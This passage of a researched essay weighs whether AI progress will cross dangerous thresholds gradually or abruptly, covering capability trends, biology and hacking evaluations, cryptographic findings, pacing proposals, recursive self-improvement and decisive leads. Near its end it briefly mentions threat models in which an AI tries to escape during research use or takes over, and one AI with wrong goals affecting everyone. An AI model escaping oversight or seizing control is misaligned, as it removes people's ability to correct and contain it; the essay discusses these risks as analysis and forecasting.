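Public scores also lag behind the companies' unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on charts that Anthropic released in December, points out three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2. A company's internal models may therefore have already passed a threshold that looks distant to outsiders.

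### Why a smooth trend can bring a sudden practical change

METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 suggest how quickly AI can go from usually failing at a task to usually succeeding. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 25 minutes. The longer tasks are about five and a half times the length of the shorter ones, or two and a half doublings. Because METR fits a symmetrical curve, success on tasks of a fixed length should rise from 20% to 80% over about five doublings. That would take almost three years at the seven months per doubling that METR first estimated in early 2025, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

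The curve in this calculation is smooth, but people who use the system will probably notice a more sudden change. A programmer gains little from an assistant that fails four times out of five, because finding the errors takes longer than doing the work. Once it succeeds four times out of five, the programmer can hand over the task and check the result. Something like this happened with coding assistants in 2025. They were moderately useful in February, and by November programmers were giving them whole projects, though no model released in between was a large improvement on the last.

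Equal steps on a graph may also represent unequal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's older tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Once a model could do the short ones, it could do nearly all of them, so its horizon rose sharply with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. The straight line on METR's chart is therefore partly a product of the units.

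### Trials of AI help in biology

For biological weapons, the AI ability that worries people most is helping an untrained person do what now takes an expert. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials that measure this ability. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds.

In January 2024, OpenAI published one of the first large trials. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers for accuracy out of ten. Average scores were higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

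Sixteen months later, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a smaller trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had a version of Claude without safeguards averaged 63%. By then AI was also beating specialists on some written tests. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which covers practical laboratory problems, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

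Later studies separated knowledge from laboratory skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, sometimes for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and on three of the four tests with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

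Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Between June and August 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

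This fits the failure of Aum Shinrikyo, which lacked practical skill. In sixteen months, AI went from giving no measurable help on written tasks to more than doubling people's scores. In laboratory work it had made little clear difference by the summer of 2025, though the range of uncertainty is wide enough to include a large benefit. Such evidence also arrives slowly. The trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. If the length of software task that AI can finish doubles every four months, it would have grown fourfold in that time. The result does not measure what the models of December 2026 can do.

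On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections that it had never used before. OpenAI took a similar step in July by treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies described this as a precaution, because neither had shown that its model could really help a novice cause severe harm.

### Computer security in 2026

Hacking abilities have grown faster and more visibly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on self-contained problems in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this task length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer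 models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends.

It was too early to tell whether the results marked a new trend or an isolated jump, and the test was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the models. The longest task took 12 hours. Only six took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute had limited how much text each model could process per task because, without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

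AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step simulation in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. If the steps were independent, those results would correspond to success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step. With ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could be luck. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed it, and AISI notes that capability can jump in this way without a new model release.

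These networks had no active defenders, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. Real targets are often harder. Even so, intelligence agencies warned in a joint statement in June 2026 that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than a hundred companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The company planned to limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

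### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Breaking it is a capability with a sharp threshold, because a cipher that would take a million years to break protects people about as well as one that would take a billion, until somebody finds a practical attack.

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which announced two results its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. The other improved the known attacks on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that outsiders could easily check the first result by running the attack on a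 weaker version of the scheme. The second was harder to check, because a computer-verified proof still depends on experts stating the right theorem.

Less than five months later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

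The models found an existing weakness that people had overlooked, through the kind of directed search that worries Nielsen. The discovery may have been abrupt, but the harm need not be, because replacement standards already exist. Both companies are moving up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Few hospitals or water companies could respond that quickly. If the weakness turns out to affect message encryption, switching also can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

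Whether defenders have enough time depends on when somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests a third with similar models could do so fairly soon, but very few organizations have such models. Anthropic cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses early, but it doesn't settle how quickly companies should build models that are better at finding them.

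### Thresholds that companies set in advance

Most leading developers have published a framework that names certain dangerous abilities before any model has them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with a basic technical background create and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The developer promises not to go ahead with a model that reaches that level without safeguards the developer considers sufficient. Preparing the response in advance is meant to keep the response lag short when the danger appears.

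When a model crosses a threshold, companies usually add two kinds of protection. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 includes security measures that make the model harder to steal, and filters that block requests related to weapons. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model rated "high" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "critical" also needs them during development. Companies can also give different people different versions of a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

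These rules work best if tests can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that has become difficult. If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task, and the testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it almost certainly can't do the real task. If it passes, the test was too easy to settle whether it can. Once the best models pass nearly everything, as they did in the British hacking tests, the company has to treat the threshold as crossed or rely on judgment.

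Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for dangerous capability. Precautions are a fairly small burden in biology, where filters inconvenience a small number of researchers. The burden is larger in computer security, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. It is larger still when the safeguard would be to stop using a model for the company's own research.

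Outsiders now give their own opinion on that last kind of ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Its conclusions relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic, which also had a chance to edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. METR's judgment is probably an honest description of the evidence, but it is hard to turn into a rule because nobody has agreed how unlikely a dangerous ability must be before a company can go ahead.

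A threshold also has to apply at the right time. If a company tests a model only before release, employees may already have been using it for months. That test also doesn't cover later versions of the model, which the British results show can do things the first one could not.

### Proposals to limit the pace

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits to pretraining loss and other measures. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model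 will be before the second stage of training. But he lists drawbacks to using it as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, so companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, where aligning models brings its own problems. As Lorica notes, Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that the first worry is realistic, since a cap on loss would have allowed a 22-point rise. A cap on computing power might have allowed an even larger one. Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on advanced AI.

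Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is zero even once, the perplexity is infinite. A company could therefore build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, and it would appear to be the worst model in the world. An auditor would catch that trick, but might not catch subtler ones.

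Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about an overhang of better algorithms, which companies would keep discovering while the limit held. They still support the proposal, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the faster progress afterwards, but they would prefer to limit research on algorithms as well.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of this in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the most advanced systems in general. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the programme but considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate.

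A speed limit suits dangers that grow smoothly but too fast for defenders, as hacking ability seems to have done. Pachocki's version is more ambitious because it ties capability to a defence instead of to the calendar, so the gap between the two could not keep growing. But that defence is the ability to monitor AI, which would do little for a hospital that needs to replace its encryption or a laboratory supplier that doesn't yet screen its orders, and both may take much longer to respond. Slower progress on an index also wouldn't necessarily make a sharp threshold like the one in cryptography more gradual. It might only postpone the discovery, which is useful if people spend the time changing their systems.

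The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States comes closest to a legal limit on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require such limits. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could notice a jump in capability before the public did, which a limit on average growth can't guarantee. But the draft has only one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At 14 points a year, the index would rise 21 points in that time, almost the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

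## Whether AI that does AI research would make later crossings abrupt

For most of AI's history, people did all the research, so a company could speed it up only by hiring people and buying chips. If AI systems do most of that research, each improvement in AI also improves the workforce that produces the next one. The full form of this loop, in which AI designs its own successors, is called recursive self-improvement. Kaplan thinks developers must not allow it without human oversight, because they are still so uncertain about alignment. Past smooth trends would be a poor guide to it, because they mostly came from research without this loop.

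AI that does AI research could speed up progress enough that AI passes several thresholds close together. Suppose that at the old pace, AI would gain three dangerous abilities after two, five and eight years. At three times the old pace, it would gain them after 8, 20 and 32 months. At ten times the old pace, it would have all three within ten months, and a government that needed a year to prepare would not be ready for any of them.

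### The feedback condition

Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given number of chips. When it doubles, the same chips can do roughly twice as much research, for example by running twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

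Forecasters summarize this with one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and efficiency has just doubled. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, and twice the workforce is available to do it. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2.

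If r is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research and takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the later ones go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 months | 1 month | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months | 25 months |
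| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 13 months | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 64 months | 340 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take about a year if r is 2 and effectively never happen if r is 0.5, although the first few months look similar in both cases.

When r is above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite efficiency, which is impossible. In practice r would fall as the software approached the best efficiency the chips allow, but nobody knows how far away that limit is. When r is below 1, progress fades only if nobody adds chips. If the number of chips doubled every year and r were 0.7, software efficiency would settle at about 2.3 doublings a year. Progress at that rate might still be too fast for many defences, but it wouldn't keep accelerating.

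### Estimates of the return on research

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. They got roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which is below the threshold of 1, and 1.4 for image recognition, which is above it. Neither is much like training a large language model, and records of how much research went into either are poor.

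Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, and a colleague used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They guess that once AI fully automates AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

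*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a sense of scale by citing an estimate that a millionfold gain in efficiency might mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers don't deserve much faith. That caution seems right, since the central value of r is so close to 1 that a modest error would change the answer completely.

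### Computing power, experiments and stubborn tasks

So far the calculation has assumed that research needs nothing except researchers. AI research also needs experiments, and these use scarce chips. Economists often start with a simple rule in which both inputs matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Doubling the AI workforce then raises research output by only 41%. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress accelerates only when r is above 2. If r were 1.2, progress would slow, with each doubling taking 26% longer than the last.

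More efficient software might also let researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which would bring the condition back to 1. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some advances show their value only at large scale, so researchers who could run only small experiments might miss them. It credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at that scale. A large training run also takes weeks or months, however quickly an AI system could analyze the results.

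Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI makes 90% of research work 20 times faster and the other 10% stays at human speed, research as a whole speeds up only about sevenfold. Even if the 90% took no time, research would speed up only tenfold. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from the company, where people now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it.

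Amdahl's law still allows research to accelerate abruptly. Automating 90% of the work can speed it up at most tenfold, but automating 99% raises that limit to a hundredfold, so automating the last few tasks has the largest effect. A laboratory that seemed stuck could speed up sharply once AI learned those tasks.

People most often expect research judgement, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, to be the last research task that AI automates. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and that of the best April 2026 model in 64%. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred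 the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI's judgement seems to be improving, but these models were still far from being able to replace a good researcher who is choosing well.

### How much AI speeds up research now

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

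The estimates vary widely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the case on trust.

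A twofold increase in overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Capabilities improve partly because companies use more computing power, which AI researchers don't directly speed up. Software therefore has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
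2. If experiments matter as much as labour, this takes the square of that increase in labour, or about four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the required increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, which fits, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. In another survey, in March 2026, the median respondent among 130 research staff said AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

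Tests with fixed goals are more objective. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, AI agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between poor and perfect supervision, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

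Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at least twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it might do so very soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

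None of this measures r. AI would speed up research for a while even if r were 0.5, just as hiring thousands of good researchers would. To know whether progress will keep accelerating, we would need to know whether the speed-up keeps growing while computing power stays fixed, which the public evidence can't show. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

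### Forecasts that depend on one assumption

The forecasting group AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By November 2026, the group's median date for a more advanced milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts, was July 2027.

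METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the December model for having 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which controls whether the growth of AI's time horizon accelerates, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight parameters, but its assumptions could still be wrong.

In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a variant of the latest AI Futures model to show how much the forecast depends on tasks that are hard to check. The variant separates two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which developers can check fairly easily. The other is recognizing whether a better score reflects anything useful, which may take real-world testing. In this model, AI outperforms top experts by June 2027 if it improves equally fast at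 both, and by February 2029 if it improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast. The extra twenty months would be very valuable for preparation, but still short compared with most of the response lags discussed so far.

### Whether the change would be sudden or continuous

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that small improvements can produce a huge difference in ability. Human brains have much the same structure as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time, yet only humans went to the moon. AI might cross a similar threshold when it gets better long-term memory or becomes able to build better AI. Nobody knows where these thresholds are, so a steady trend can't show that AI is far from one.

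Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay. He argued that chimpanzees had very little ability to develop technology because evolution wasn't selecting for it. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so a slightly weaker version of any very powerful system should exist first and already be changing the world. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

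Continuous change can still be extremely fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that he wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. World output grows by about 3% a year and has never come close to doubling in four years. If Christiano's new forecast is right, the economic upheaval he once expected as a warning would not come before a takeover.

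Garfinkel thinks companies would be more likely to automate research task by task, with people and AI working together throughout, than to hand all of it to one system at once. Many feedback loops already exist, such as computers that help engineers design better computers, and they haven't led to explosive growth.

Anthropic's experience supports part of this. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% of it by May 2026. People handed over the work step by step, but they handed over most of it in about fifteen months. Developers would probably see smaller failures first, as Garfinkel expects, but might have only weeks to fix each one before the next generation of models arrived.

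People also disagree about whether faster research would produce fundamentally different models. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models fundamentally different, because good ideas will matter more once engineering is easy. Anthropic replies that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If Lambert is right, hacking could still become much more dangerous, since it is largely engineering, but a takeover by superintelligent AI would be less likely.

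Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly, so speed affects only how soon people have to act. Christiano and Garfinkel think continuity matters because it lets people test safety methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. This advantage shrinks as the time between model generations gets shorter. A safety team that needs three months to study each model can study every generation if a new one comes out every six months, but only one in three if a new one comes out every month.

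### From the laboratory to the world

Even a sudden jump in AI capability inside a laboratory may take years to affect most people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how quickly people adopt it. Hospitals and banks have to test it, change their procedures and satisfy regulators. Factories took around forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganize their buildings and their work to suit the motors.

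Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should mainly make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, instead of trying to prevent a sudden takeover. They also distinguish capability from power, because a very intelligent system can still have little effect if people don't give it control over anything important.

Anthropic expects rapid research but accepts much of the argument about adoption, noting that greater intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change within months, and so to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment.

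Slow adoption is less reassuring about catastrophes. A cyberattack needs only one capable attacker, whereas protection has to reach every hospital and water company. In the first weeks of a project to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and fixing them became the bottleneck. In cases like this, slow adoption holds back defenders more than attackers, which lengthens the response lag.

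Some dangers don't require a company to release its model. Somebody might steal it, executives might use it to seize power, or the AI might try to escape while employees were using it for research. Outsiders would have little warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who sees only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, while the unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

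Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders notice an abrupt advance inside the lab before they felt its effects. But the company would have to publish them often, because an annual report would be of little use if the important change took four months.

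### Whether one developer could gain a decisive lead

A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for one developer or country to overpower its rivals or permanently stop them from catching up. Continuous progress could produce such a lead, though people usually associate it with a sudden jump. When progress accelerates, a developer that stays the same number of months ahead of its rivals gets further ahead in capability.

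Suppose two developers follow the r = 2 path from the earlier table, and one starts three months after the other. When the second developer starts, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower has completed only four, so the gap has grown to 64-fold without either developer making a jump. If r is 0.7 instead, the gap starts at about 1.7-fold and shrinks to about 1.15-fold by the leader's fifth doubling.

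This calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but ideas leak, employees change jobs, and companies copy each other. Anthropic claims that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back, but that they have stayed close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones and partly through loopholes in export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stricter controls, but its claim is plausible. Training on a leader's outputs would work much less well if the leader kept its best models secret and used them only for research.

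Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, compare a feedback loop in which AI improves only software with loops in which it also designs better chips or builds more of them. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it can happen on chips the leader already owns. If progress also depends on making more chips, they expect power to spread more widely, because chip production involves many companies and countries.

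Even a developer with vastly better AI might lack the factories, soldiers or political support to control anybody. Similarly, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at first and did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. On the other hand, an AI developer could copy its AI workers as soon as it had chips to run them, and might disable a rival's computers without an army.

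A decisive lead could reduce some risks and increase others. A leader that is far ahead could slow down without being overtaken, while competitors that are nearly level have a reason to neglect safety. But with a large lead, one group's mistakes, or one AI system with the wrong goals, could affect everybody before a rival was strong enough to resist. If the leader used its advantage to take permanent control, the result could be what Ord calls a "world in chains".
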